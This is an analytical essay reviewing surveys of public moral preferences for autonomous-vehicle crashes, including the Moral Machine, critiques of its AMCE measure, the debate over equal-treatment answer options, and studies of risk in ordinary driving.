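The table lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest worldwide. Awad and colleagues give few of the worldwide values as numbers, but they plot the AMCEs of 130 countries, and the chart's axes show roughly how much each preference varied between countries.

| Preference | AMCE in individual countries (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 |
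| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 |
| Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.09 |

The figures for status come only from scenarios with homeless people and executives. Awad and colleagues suggest the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussing machine ethics. In the accepted manuscript, they added that the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course seemed too weak to matter much for policy, but the published article omits this.

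Random error is negligible in the worldwide figures. The standard error for age is 0.0008, and unlike the Wuppertal team's test, it accounts for the similarity between one person's answers. The figures are harder to interpret. Where the AMCE for humans over pets was only 0.3, respondents sacrificed the humans in about 35% of cases. Some of them may have been reacting to something else, such as a red light or the presence of a criminal. When a character was alone on its side, respondents spared criminals less often than dogs, though more often than cats. Others may not have taken the task seriously, since the website was designed as a sort of game.

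Awad and colleagues checked whether the website's format had affected the results. The AMCEs, which measure the strength of each preference, were nearly the same wherever a scenario came in the session and whichever side of the screen an outcome appeared on. Phone users, who saw one outcome at a time, differed somewhat from desktop users, but all nine preferences pointed in the same direction. Some people might have changed their answers after seeing the summary at the end of a session, but using only each person's first complete session also changed the results little.

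People who opened the text description had stronger preferences. Awad and colleagues infer that the published effects may be too small, since some users may not have recognized the small figures in the pictures. But users chose whether to open the description, so the difference could also arise because careful people were more likely to open it.

All these checks compare one part of the data with another, so they would miss a bias that affects every answer, such as one caused by the lack of a third option. They also provide little evidence about people who never visited the site.

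### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They expressed each AMCE as the number of standard deviations a country was above or below the average country. They then clustered the countries, starting with each one on its own and repeatedly merging the most similar groups until three large clusters remained.

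The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. Preferences for younger people and for people of higher status were weakest in the East and strongest in the South. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians and for people who obey the law varied little between the clusters.

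These groupings have some connection with culture. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine clusters instead, 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, according to a standard map of world cultures, a far higher share than in random groupings. The more a country differed from the United States in a worldwide survey of values, the more its answers differed from American ones, with a rank correlation of 0.49. In a regression, cultural and geographical distance together accounted for 18% of the variation in how far answers differed from American ones, so most of it has other causes.

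The common scale makes the differences between countries look larger than they are. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which uses the Moral Machine to test robots controlled by language models, takes its country scores from the project's website, where the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. For sparing more people over fewer, Japan has a score of 0.00, China 0.21, Mexico 0.53 and the United States 0.68. Japan's score means that its preference was the weakest, but Japanese respondents still usually spared the larger group. The lowest AMCE of any country was around 0.4 and the highest around 0.6, so respondents spared the larger group about 70% of the time in the country with the weakest preference and 80% in the country with the strongest.

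Chance probably accounts for part of even that range. If 101 people each complete one session, they give roughly 200 answers about number. An AMCE from 200 answers has a margin of error of about ±0.12, which is more than half the distance between the most and least extreme countries. Chance most affects the results for countries with few respondents.

### What an AMCE leaves out

An AMCE averages over people as well as scenarios, so it combines how many people have a preference with how often that preference outweighs everything else they see. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can even indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers.

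*Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces an example of an election with five voters. The candidates are a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters care mostly about party but prefer the man when both candidates are from the same party. The other two care mostly about gender and rank both women above both men. If every candidate runs against every other, the men get 14 of the 30 votes and the women get 16. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of being male is therefore −1/15, although three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party.

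The same thing could happen with crash victims. Suppose three of five respondents always spare the group that is obeying the law, and spare the younger group when there is no legal difference. The other two always spare the older group. If the younger group is jaywalking in a third of the scenarios, the older group in another third and neither in the rest, the three spare the younger group two-thirds of the time and the two never do. The younger group is then spared in 40% of cases and the AMCE for youth is −0.20, even though three of the five respondents would spare the younger group if the groups differed only in age.

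This matters less for the large effects. An AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the younger group would involve the fewest supporters if 49% of respondents spared that group every time and everyone else split exactly evenly. Few people are that consistent, so a majority of respondents very likely spare the younger group more often than not. Small effects are compatible with many different patterns of preference. An AMCE of 0.10 for women over men could mean that everyone spares women 55% of the time, or that 10% of people always spare women and the rest have no preference. Each session has only two gender scenarios, which is too few to distinguish a respondent who always spares women from one who has a slight preference or none.

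According to Imai, the defenders of the AMCE (Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto) accept the mathematics but reply that the AMCE measures how a feature changes a candidate's average vote share, which is useful to know about elections. Imai concludes that the dispute is about which quantity suits which purpose. In a crash, however, nobody is competing for votes. An engineer deciding whether a car should consider age at all would probably want to know how many people think it should, and the AMCE does not provide that number.

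An AMCE also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose respondents spare the younger group 90% of the time when both groups are crossing legally, but only 60% of the time when the younger group is jaywalking. The AMCE for age is then 0.80 in the legal scenarios and 0.20 in the jaywalking ones. An equal mix gives 0.50, while a mix with 10% jaywalking gives 0.74. Imai warns against using an equal mix without a reason, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their own mix does not reflect how often these situations occur in reality.

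The ranking of the preferences also depends partly on which scenarios are counted. In the published data, women always faced men and younger people always faced older ones. The website later added some scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, which the researchers left out of the main results. They expected that giving these scenarios equal weight would halve the AMCEs for age, gender, fitness, status and species, because a feature cannot affect the choice when both sides share it. The AMCE for number would stay the same, and those for legality, pedestrians and staying on course would rise. Age, which ranked third, would then fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, probably below obeying the law, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Leaving the new scenarios out was reasonable, because they would have made the nine features harder to compare.

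Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modeled three dilemmas on the Moral Machine but added the option of ignoring who the victims are. Their results suggest that people mainly want this, and that they prefer to do it by letting the car stay on course. In the Moral Machine, however, staying on course had the smallest AMCE. Users who wanted the car to ignore the victims' characteristics could express this only indirectly, for example by choosing to stay on course 13 times in a row, and evidently not many did.

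Despite these limits, some researchers now treat the nine AMCEs as a standard for language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each model 10,000 scenarios and measures the distance between its AMCEs and the human ones. A model that ignored age would have an AMCE of zero for age, putting it at least 0.49 from the human result. It would score poorly for a policy that many human respondents might have chosen if the survey had allowed it.

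### A crash without uncertainty

The most common objection to the Moral Machine is that its crashes are unrealistic. The car's brakes have failed, so it cannot slow down as it normally would. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica had slowed by almost two-thirds before impact. The scenarios also treat passengers whose car hits a concrete barrier as certain to die, just like pedestrians, although seat belts and airbags give passengers a much better chance of surviving. A car's camera also does not reveal who is an executive or a criminal, and the software in the Wuppertal study had a single category for all humans.

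Veljko Dubljević, who studies science, technology and society at North Carolina State University, objects that the scenarios test the wrong kind of moral decision. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, he points out that few people mean to hurt anyone on the road, and that accidents often result from low-stakes decisions such as driving slightly too fast. Some researchers have therefore turned to simulations of ordinary traffic, as in *Goodness behind a wheel*.

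Awad and colleagues concede that it is technologically unrealistic to assume certain death and perfect recognition, but say they needed these assumptions to keep the project manageable. Three levels of risk for each group would have turned 26 million scenarios into more than 230 million. But conjoint analysis needs only enough answers for each feature, not an answer to every scenario, and 39.6 million answers were more than enough. The better reason for leaving out uncertainty is probably that probabilities are hard to show in a picture that people look at for a few seconds. Neither reason shows that people would make the same choices if a child had a 30% chance of dying and an adult had a 60% chance.

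Awad and colleagues' other defense is that society should agree in advance on how to resolve the dilemmas such crashes pose, however rare they are. Nobody knows how often human drivers face these dilemmas, because those who die cannot report them and those who survive may not have noticed.

That is reasonable for a discussion about principles, but the rarity of real dilemmas matters once a car has to follow the rule. The software must first detect that a crash is unavoidable, and it will sometimes be wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose that a real dilemma occurs once in a billion miles and that the software wrongly detects one every 100 million miles. There would then be ten false dilemmas for every real one, and in each the car might swerve toward someone who had been in no danger. The rarer real dilemmas are, the more reliable the detection has to be for the rule to do more good than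 harm.

The objection does not apply equally to all nine features. A car can often tell people from animals, count them and see a traffic light, and it may be able to distinguish a small child from an adult. It has no comparable way to find out someone's job. Awad and colleagues say that they do not endorse valuing some people above others or suggest that cars should discriminate on these grounds. The results for status and fitness are more useful as evidence of respondents' attitudes than as instructions for a car.

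In their accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues say they also wanted the data to serve as a baseline, because they expected that preferences might change once automated vehicles had faced real dilemmas and people had died. The scenarios do not have to be realistic for this purpose, as long as somebody later asks comparable people the same questions.

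## How answer options and wording change the result

The Moral Machine gave users no option to say that a car should ignore who the victims are. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much difference such an option makes. Their article started a dispute with the Moral Machine researchers that later experiments have partly settled.

### An option to treat people equally

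Bigman and Gray, two psychologists, replaced the pictures with eight direct questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's features except species. The question about age asked whether programmers should make self-driving cars kill elderly people to save children, or kill children to save elderly people. Some participants, chosen at random, had only those two options, while the others could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". Because the assignment was random, any difference in the results beyond chance comes from the extra option. The final samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons roughly matched their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity.

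Among participants who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. Among those who could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for age, at 77.3%, and for every other question except whether to save more or fewer people.

The two gender figures come from different participants, but the random draw made the groups similar. At least 85% of people would therefore probably save the women under the first version and choose equal treatment under the second. These answers are consistent, because someone who thinks gender should play no part but has to pick a side may pick women for a very slight reason. In a forced choice, that answer looks the same as one based on a firm conviction.

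This may also explain why the preference for saving women was stronger in Bigman and Gray's study than in the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray write that their forced-choice results closely match the Moral Machine's, but for gender only the direction matches. Their respondents chose to save women 87.7% of the time, a gap of 75 points between women and men, while the AMCEs for gender in the Moral Machine's countries ranged from about 0 to 0.3, or 30 points at most. In the Moral Machine, a red light or the car's path could outweigh a slight preference for women, whereas Bigman and Gray's question gave respondents only gender to decide by.

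The third option might have been popular just because it did not mention killing. So Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%), status (84.7%) and age (61.1%). But when the choice was between people who had obeyed the law and people who had not, 53.1% wanted the car to spare those who had.

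In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the structure of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This is weaker evidence than the percentage makes it look, because it was another forced choice and it bundled the personal features together. A participant who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled by sparing the rich had to reject all the personal features.

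Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made users choose between black and white victims. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They argue that the same caution applies to the features the actual website included.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that the way researchers ask a question can change the result, but they object that the third option, equality, is worded only in pleasant terms while the first two specify who will be killed. They suggest that an equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They regard the wording in Bigman and Gray's second study as halfway between these two versions, and note that it lowered the share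 of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The objection is fair, but the drop in support does not measure the effect of wording alone. The first study used British and American samples that resembled the population. The second, about three months later, used a convenience sample of Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some of the drop could be due to the different participants. Randomly assigning the pleasant, neutral and grim wordings within one sample would separate the two causes. Support for ignoring age fell more than support for ignoring gender, by 16 points compared with five.

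Awad and colleagues also argue that users who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided each scenario on other grounds, and that if enough of them had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. Results from Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group suggest that people don't behave this way. Nearly everyone in the group presumably thought that cars should ignore gender, yet the group favored saving women over men. A forced choice can therefore show a strong effect for a feature even when almost everyone wants cars to ignore it.

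The reply's main new evidence comes from the Moral Machine's closing questionnaire, which had a slider for each of the nine features. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could express indifference by leaving it in the middle. The middle had no label, so wording could not make that choice attractive. The reply reports the final slider positions for 585,531 users.

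On the slider, most users wanted the car to save humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians crossing legally, and the middle was not the most common position for any of these. All four were also strong preferences in the scenarios. The middle was the most common position for saving women, fit people and pedestrians, and for staying on course, which were all weak preferences in the scenarios. Status was the exception, because users had tended to save people of higher status in the scenarios but mostly chose to treat high and low status alike on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the scenario answers reflected an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

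However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference rather than in the middle. The website had calculated this estimate from the user's choices in the scenarios. A user who was in a hurry or had no view could leave a slider where it was and so confirm the Moral Machine's result without meaning to. People also tend to adjust too little from a starting point that somebody else has set. The estimates must have been crude, since a session contained only two scenarios designed to test age.

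Awad and colleagues point out in their reply that more than 99% of the users moved at least one slider, but the number who moved a given slider ranged from 581,496 down to 190,862. Two-thirds of the users left the least-used slider alone. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those who had moved the slider in question and found a similar pattern. This excludes users who did nothing, but it also excludes those who looked at the estimate and agreed with it. It also does not correct for users who moved the slider only a little from a misleading starting position.

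The sliders are therefore stronger evidence where they disagree with the scenarios than where they agree. Part of the agreement on age, for example, may come from the sliders' starting positions. The result for status, where the two disagree, is the most convincing of the nine because users had to move the slider away from a position set by their own earlier choices. Giving each user a random starting position would have fixed the problem and shown how large it was.

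When the features are compared one at a time, the two teams disagree mainly about age. The slider results support Bigman and Gray on gender, fitness and status, because the most common answer was to treat people alike. Both teams found that people want to save the larger group. On obeying the law, the slider results match Bigman and Gray's second study but not their first.

### What "equally" could mean

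Paulo and colleagues, one of whom is Bigman, think that the third option was too vague. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Treating them equally could mean giving each the same chance of survival, in which case the car should in effect toss a coin. It could also mean ignoring gender and staying in the lane, in which case the two don't have equal chances, but the woman dies because of where she was standing and not because of her gender.

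Paulo and colleagues therefore prefer the term impartiality, in the sense used by the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial in a given respect if that respect does not influence it. Impartiality about gender rules out gender-based reasons for a decision, but does not determine where the car should steer. The car still needs a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, alternating from one crash to the next, or saving the larger number.

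These rules can lead to very different results. If one person is on one side and three are on the other, choosing at random gives the group of three no better chance than the single person. Paulo and colleagues also describe a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Choosing at random among all three options would kill both people one time in three. A sensible rule would first exclude the option that kills both and then choose at random between the other two.

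To find out which rules people accept, the researchers gave 102 participants nine short dilemmas about a car that must run over one of two people. The pairs were a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each pair appeared three times, once each with inaction, random choice and alternation as the third option. The wording met the objection about the missing word "kill". For example, the alternation option said that the car would alternate between "running over the doctor (killing the doctor)" and doing the same to the homeless person.

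Participants chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender, 74% for status and 41% for age. Inaction was the most popular rule, at 76% across the three pairs, followed by random choice at 67% and alternation at 61%. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports a similar finding by another team, Meder and colleagues, whose participants generally preferred the car to stay in its lane and thought this morally acceptable even when it did not minimize expected harm.

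A participant who picks inaction may simply prefer it, whoever the victims are. But all three rules won a majority overall, and what they share is that they ignore personal features, so impartiality is probably a large part of their appeal.

The age result is far from Bigman and Gray's, as the table shows.

| Study | The impartial option | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | treat both groups' lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
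| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | stay on course, choose at random or alternate, with the killing spelled out | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Chance does not explain the gap. With 102 participants, the margin of error for the lowest age figure is about ten points, which leaves it well short of 61%. Paulo and colleagues point to the framing. Bigman and Gray asked people directly whether they wanted equal treatment, without saying what that would involve, while the newer study offered only specific rules. A participant who wanted the car to ignore age but found alternation absurd had to choose to save the child or the elderly person. This can account for only part of the gap, though, because even inaction did just eight points better than the average of the three rules. The studies also differed in other ways,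 including the four and a half years between them and the use of one child and one elderly person instead of groups.

The gender column suggests a further explanation, because the same changes in wording lowered the gender figure by only eight points, compared with 36 for age. Few people seem to believe that a man's death is much better or worse than a woman's, so describing the deaths more vividly gives them little reason to change their answer. Many do believe that a child's death is worse than an old person's, and an option that has the car kill the child in every second crash reminds them of this in a way that the word "equally" does not.

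### Leaving the decision to chance

In 2021 experiments that Paulo and colleagues summarize, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara studied random choice on its own, measuring moral outrage instead of preference. Participants were more outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group than by cars that killed them through a random choice, even if the participant did not favor that group. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer randomness to deliberate selection. Paulo and colleagues think people were responding to the impartiality of the random choice and have no special liking for chance, which would fit the greater popularity of inaction in their own study.

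A substantial minority of people choose to randomize even when one option kills more people, which a desire for impartiality between individuals would not explain by itself. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) asked 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two pedestrians on the opposite sidewalk. The pedestrians differed only in number. Of the respondents, 67.6% wanted the car to kill the one and 30.6% wanted a random draw with equal chances, although this raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1.5.

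Bodenschatz and colleagues had first tried a version with money at a German university. Students earned about €8.70 each for a tedious task. One student in each group of four decided whether to cancel one other member's pay, cancel the pay of the remaining two, or let a computer choose between these options at random. When the decision was hypothetical, 34.6% of 52 students let the computer choose. When it was real, 46% of 50 did. The researchers infer that people are more drawn to randomizing when the consequences are real, but with samples this small, a difference of 11 points could easily be due to chance.

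Another 72 students divided 100 points among the three possible decisions according to how moral each was. Half gave the most points to the random draw, and 45.8% to canceling one person's pay. This counts against the suspicion that people randomize only to avoid responsibility.

Random choice was more popular when it was unclear which outcome was better. In a hospital scenario, an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Just over half of the 372 participants preferred a random choice. The scenario changed both the setting and the victims, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the increase.

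The question can affect the result as much as the answer options do. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports an online survey of 330 people, who rated random decisions as the most just and morally right, yet slightly more of them said they preferred decisions that followed ethical rules. A survey with only one of these questions would have shown support for either randomness or ethical rules, depending on which question it included.

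An early reader poll on the website Robohub asked about a car that can tell whether a biker is wearing a helmet. It included another option, that the car should not have this ability, which 30% of readers chose. Robohub added the readers who had chosen a random decision and concluded that 78% were in effect voting against the use of such data. That goes beyond what the second group had said, because they may have been happy for the car to detect helmets for other purposes, such as keeping a greater distance from riders without one.

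### Whose place the respondent takes

Researchers can also keep the options the same and change the respondent's perspective. In the Wuppertal survey, people who answered from outside the car gave higher severity ratings than people who answered as passengers, though that difference may have been noise. Experiments on crash dilemmas give stronger evidence. In four experiments reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021), participants decided as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and the action they preferred depended strongly on the perspective. People tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly have saved more lives, but this tendency weakened as the number of lives at stake grew. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants had been giving answers to make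 themselves look good.

The effect of perspective varies between studies. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen and colleagues, 2019) found differences between perspectives when the lives of a car's occupants were weighed against those of pedestrians. Participants who took the passenger's perspective were less willing than those who took an observer's or pedestrian's to have the car drive off a cliff. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passengers for a larger group of pedestrians, even when they imagined their own child on board. But they were judging which program was most moral, not saying what they would want the car to do.

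*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (Zackova and Romportl, 2018) compared two versions of one dilemma in a Czech online survey. In the first, respondents were told that they were sitting in the car, and in the second, that they were voting in a referendum on how such cars should behave. In the first version, 73.3% let the pedestrian die, compared with 79.7% in the second. The difference is small enough to be chance, and it runs opposite to what self-interest would predict.

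Zackova and Romportl nevertheless recommend the referendum version as less biased. In the other version, answers were related to some personality traits, and women chose to sacrifice themselves more often than men (35% against 21%). They found no such differences among the voters. But a test comparing the gender gaps in the two versions, based on their published counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is at best suggestive evidence that the gaps differ. It is also unclear why answers that vary with personality should be biased. Cooperative people may be more willing to give up their lives for a stranger, and a question that reveals this could be measuring their judgment correctly.

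Asking people to judge a crash as observers may reduce self-interest, but it has problems of its own. Kallioinen and colleagues found that people who watched a collision from a detached viewpoint seemed less confident in their judgments. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank and colleagues (2019) collected more than ten thousand decisions in seven studies and concluded that telling people to think as observers does not necessarily remove bias. They also found that the less time participants had, the more they tended to sacrifice the passenger instead of the pedestrian, while deliberation moved them toward saving the greater number.

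Even when people take the same impartial viewpoint, their answers depend strongly on the details of the story. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) told 1,317 Swedes to answer as impartial spectators. In the scenario, a rock has fallen in front of a car, which can either hit the rock and kill the passengers or swerve and kill the pedestrians on a crossing. Respondents sacrificed the passengers in 78% of their choices. The share fell to 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89% when they were ten-year-old children. Sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so the 78% reflects both concern for pedestrians and reluctance to swerve.

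This survey also let people skip choices, after first prompting them to answer. People who answered at least one choice skipped fewer than 3% of them. But at least 141 of the 1,458 people who finished the survey answered none, and Habla and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Some may have been objecting to the question. Letting people skip is a poor substitute for a third option, because a blank could mean that a person wanted equal treatment, could not decide or was bored.

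### Mismeasured judgments or unsettled ones

Awad and colleagues raise two possible explanations for the conflicting results. People may have a single, stable set of preferences that each method captures differently, or their preferences may be fragmented and not yet firm. Better questions will eventually identify those preferences if the first explanation is true. But if the second is true, people form their judgment partly in response to the question, so no wording can recover what they thought beforehand.

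Changed answers are evidence of unsettled judgments only if the wording or perspective changed while the morally relevant facts stayed the same. Habla and colleagues' respondents may have had a stable view that children deserve more protection than adults and jaywalkers less, in which case their choices should differ between the three versions.

By that standard, people's view of gender looks settled. About nine in ten or more want the car to ignore it under every wording of the third option, and the most common slider position is also to ignore it. The forced choice failed to measure this view. The same is largely true of status, although fewer people want the car to ignore it. Most people also want to save the larger group in nearly every format, although almost a third would leave it to chance when given that option.

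By contrast, between 41% and 77% of people want the car to ignore age, depending on the wording. Slider answers favor the young, but the sliders' starting point already did. Many people may firmly believe both that an old person's life is worth no less than anyone else's and that the death of a child is a greater loss. They may not have a settled view of which belief should prevail when a car can save only one person, so their answers change with the wording.

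The existing experiments cannot confirm this, because Bigman and Gray put the forced choice and the equality option to different people, and Paulo and colleagues always offered an impartial option. Researchers could ask the same people both kinds of question some weeks apart, show them any conflict between their answers and let them revise either one. If most people kept the same answer regardless of which question came first, they probably had a judgment that one of the questions had not captured. They probably had no such judgment if the answer they kept depended on the order.

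## Surveys about risk in ordinary driving

An automated car has to decide many times a minute how close to drive to everyone around it, even if it never has to choose between hitting a child and hitting an old man. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) describes patents that show companies working on this decision. In a 2014 patent, Google's engineers explain how a car could move away from a truck within its lane, even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other side, and how it could leave extra room for cyclists. Other patents from Google and Waymo describe a car that compares maneuvers by multiplying the size of each risk by its probability. The patents do not prove that any car on the road works this way, but if one did, somebody would have to choose the size assigned to each risk.

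Some researchers have therefore replaced the certain deaths of the trolley problem with probabilities, or with maneuvers that happen on every trip.

### A car between two other cars

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed Germans a picture of a yellow self-driving car traveling between two other vehicles. Participants could drag the yellow car left or right to whichever of 99 positions they thought it should drive in. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely but possible, and that hitting either vehicle became more likely as the yellow car got closer to it. A collision would kill everyone in the two vehicles involved. Red bars under the neighboring vehicles showed how the two probabilities changed as the car moved. The total probability of a collision was lowest exactly in the middle and grew exponentially toward either side.

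Each person judged one of 29 versions of the picture. The versions differed in how many people sat in the neighboring cars, whether a cyclist replaced the car on the right, and whether the yellow car was empty or carried the respondent.

A designer who only wants to avoid collisions would always choose the middle, but one who wants to reduce deaths might not. Suppose the car on the left carries five people and the car on the right carries one. In a million drives down the middle, an empty yellow car would hit each of them once and kill everyone inside, causing two collisions and six deaths. If moving to the right halves the chance of hitting the left car and doubles the chance of hitting the right one, there are 2.5 collisions but only 4.5 deaths. These figures are invented, but the survey presented people with a trade-off of this kind.

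On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in every pair of mirror-image situations, and close to the middle when the two vehicles each had one occupant. The shift was modest. In the researchers' regression for the empty car, the distance to the fuller vehicle grew by 2.3 positions for each one-unit increase in the ratio of occupants between the two vehicles, or about nine of the 99 positions when the ratio rises from one to five.

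People were also more reluctant to move left than right. In six situations with the fuller car on the right, the average position did not differ clearly from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this could come from the German rule about forming an emergency lane between the far left lane and the others. If so, the slider positions reflect a driving habit as well as moral judgment.

The design is better than that of most such surveys in two ways. The yellow car started at a random position, and the researchers' regressions showed no effect of that position on the final one, so the results avoid the problem with the Moral Machine's sliders. The researchers also invited some participants back and asked where a collision was least likely. The 51 people who answered with the slider put the car in the middle on average, and 50 of another 57 chose the correct picture out of two, so misunderstanding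 does not explain why people placed the car away from the middle.

Of 4,104 people, only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly took part in the survey. Krügel and Uhl describe the sample as representative of Germany. It may well be representative in age and gender, but it cannot be in how easily people understand a task like this one, because the 56% who failed the control questions were excluded.

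The picture itself may also have encouraged people to move the car. Except in the cyclist versions, the two sides differed only in the number of occupants. A person who sees "5" on one side and "1" on the other may reasonably conclude that the numbers are supposed to matter. A version in which the two cars also differed in something irrelevant, such as color, would show how far people shift the car just because the two sides look different.

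### Taking a risk for others

Participants positioned the car similarly whether or not they were riding in it. In the example above, a passenger who moves the car to the right raises their own chance of dying by a quarter, from 2 to 2.5 in a million. Krügel and Uhl found this surprising because earlier research had identified a "social dilemma" in which people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers for a larger group but do not want to ride in them. They conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death.

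That may be true, but the two results come from different questions. The dilemma appeared when Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people which car they would buy, not when they asked which program was more moral. Respondents in the German survey said where the car should drive, which is closer to the moral question. They didn't have to say whether they would buy a car that drives nearer to a truck for a stranger's benefit.

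In four experiments, *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) asked people to program their own car to save either the driver or five pedestrians when the danger was a risk of injury rather than certain death. Most people chose the pedestrians here too, but their choice depended on how much risk they perceived. The German result might therefore not hold for risks that people perceive as larger than "very small".

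Engineers have meanwhile built the policy that the Germans seemed to want. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes planning software that can minimize risk for any one road user or for all of them together. Minimizing risk for everyone together reduced total traffic risk the most, though the automated vehicle itself ran a slightly higher risk. The paper also notes that a safe maneuver can still frighten people. For example, cutting in ahead of a slower car may carry little calculated risk but make the people in that car feel endangered. The German picture could not show this because its red bars represented only the probability of a collision.

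Krügel and Uhl later put the question to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) reports that the vast majority in every country did not minimize the probability of an accident, and that the countries hardly differed. Cyclists got no more extra room than their greater vulnerability would explain. In the German survey they had received slightly more room even though every collision was equally fatal, so vulnerability could not explain the difference, which may have been due to chance or particular to Germany. Krügel and Uhl argue that countries could agree more easily on how to share everyday risk than on whom to hit. However, most of the differences the Moral Machine found between countries were also differences of degree, so the contrast between the two studies is smaller than it sounds.

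### Trolley problems with odds

The same two researchers had earlier tested whether probabilities change people's answers to the trolley problem. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) responded to critics who say that studies in which deaths are certain tell us nothing about traffic. According to the thesis, 1,011 Americans across three studies each judged one dilemma. In the standard version, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. The share was 91% when the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, and it fell gradually as their chances improved. When they had an 80% chance of survival, it was 49%.

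Five people who each have a 20% risk of dying make one expected death, the same number as on the side track. Someone who counts expected deaths therefore has no reason to prefer either option, which makes the almost even split in the last figure less surprising. Participants who had already switched sides at 50%, when the choice was between 2.5 expected deaths and one, must also have cared about something else, perhaps the chance that nobody would die.

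In the third study, an empty self-driving car had to pass either five road workers or one. The risk to the single worker was 1%, and the risk to the five ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were almost the same as in the trolley version, and 90% favored putting the single worker at risk when the probabilities were equal. Krügel concludes that moral judgments change gradually with risk, which weakens the objection that dilemmas whose outcomes are certain are useless.

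The studies would have been more informative if they had included lower risks to the group. Even at 0.2%, the lowest risk tested, the five workers together faced as many expected deaths as the one, so endangering the single person was never the worse choice by that measure. At 0.1%, it would have led to more expected deaths than endangering the group. A survey using that risk could distinguish people who count expected deaths, who would put the group at risk, from people who simply want to protect the larger group, who would not.

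### Staying in the lane

The trolley and lane-narrowing scenarios both require a choice between five people and one. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) put one person on each side and varied only the odds of hitting them. A pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car. If the car brakes in its lane, it may hit the pedestrian, and if it brakes and swerves, it may hit a bystander on the sidewalk. The risk to the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The risk to the bystander was either 50% or unknown because the car's systems could not estimate it.

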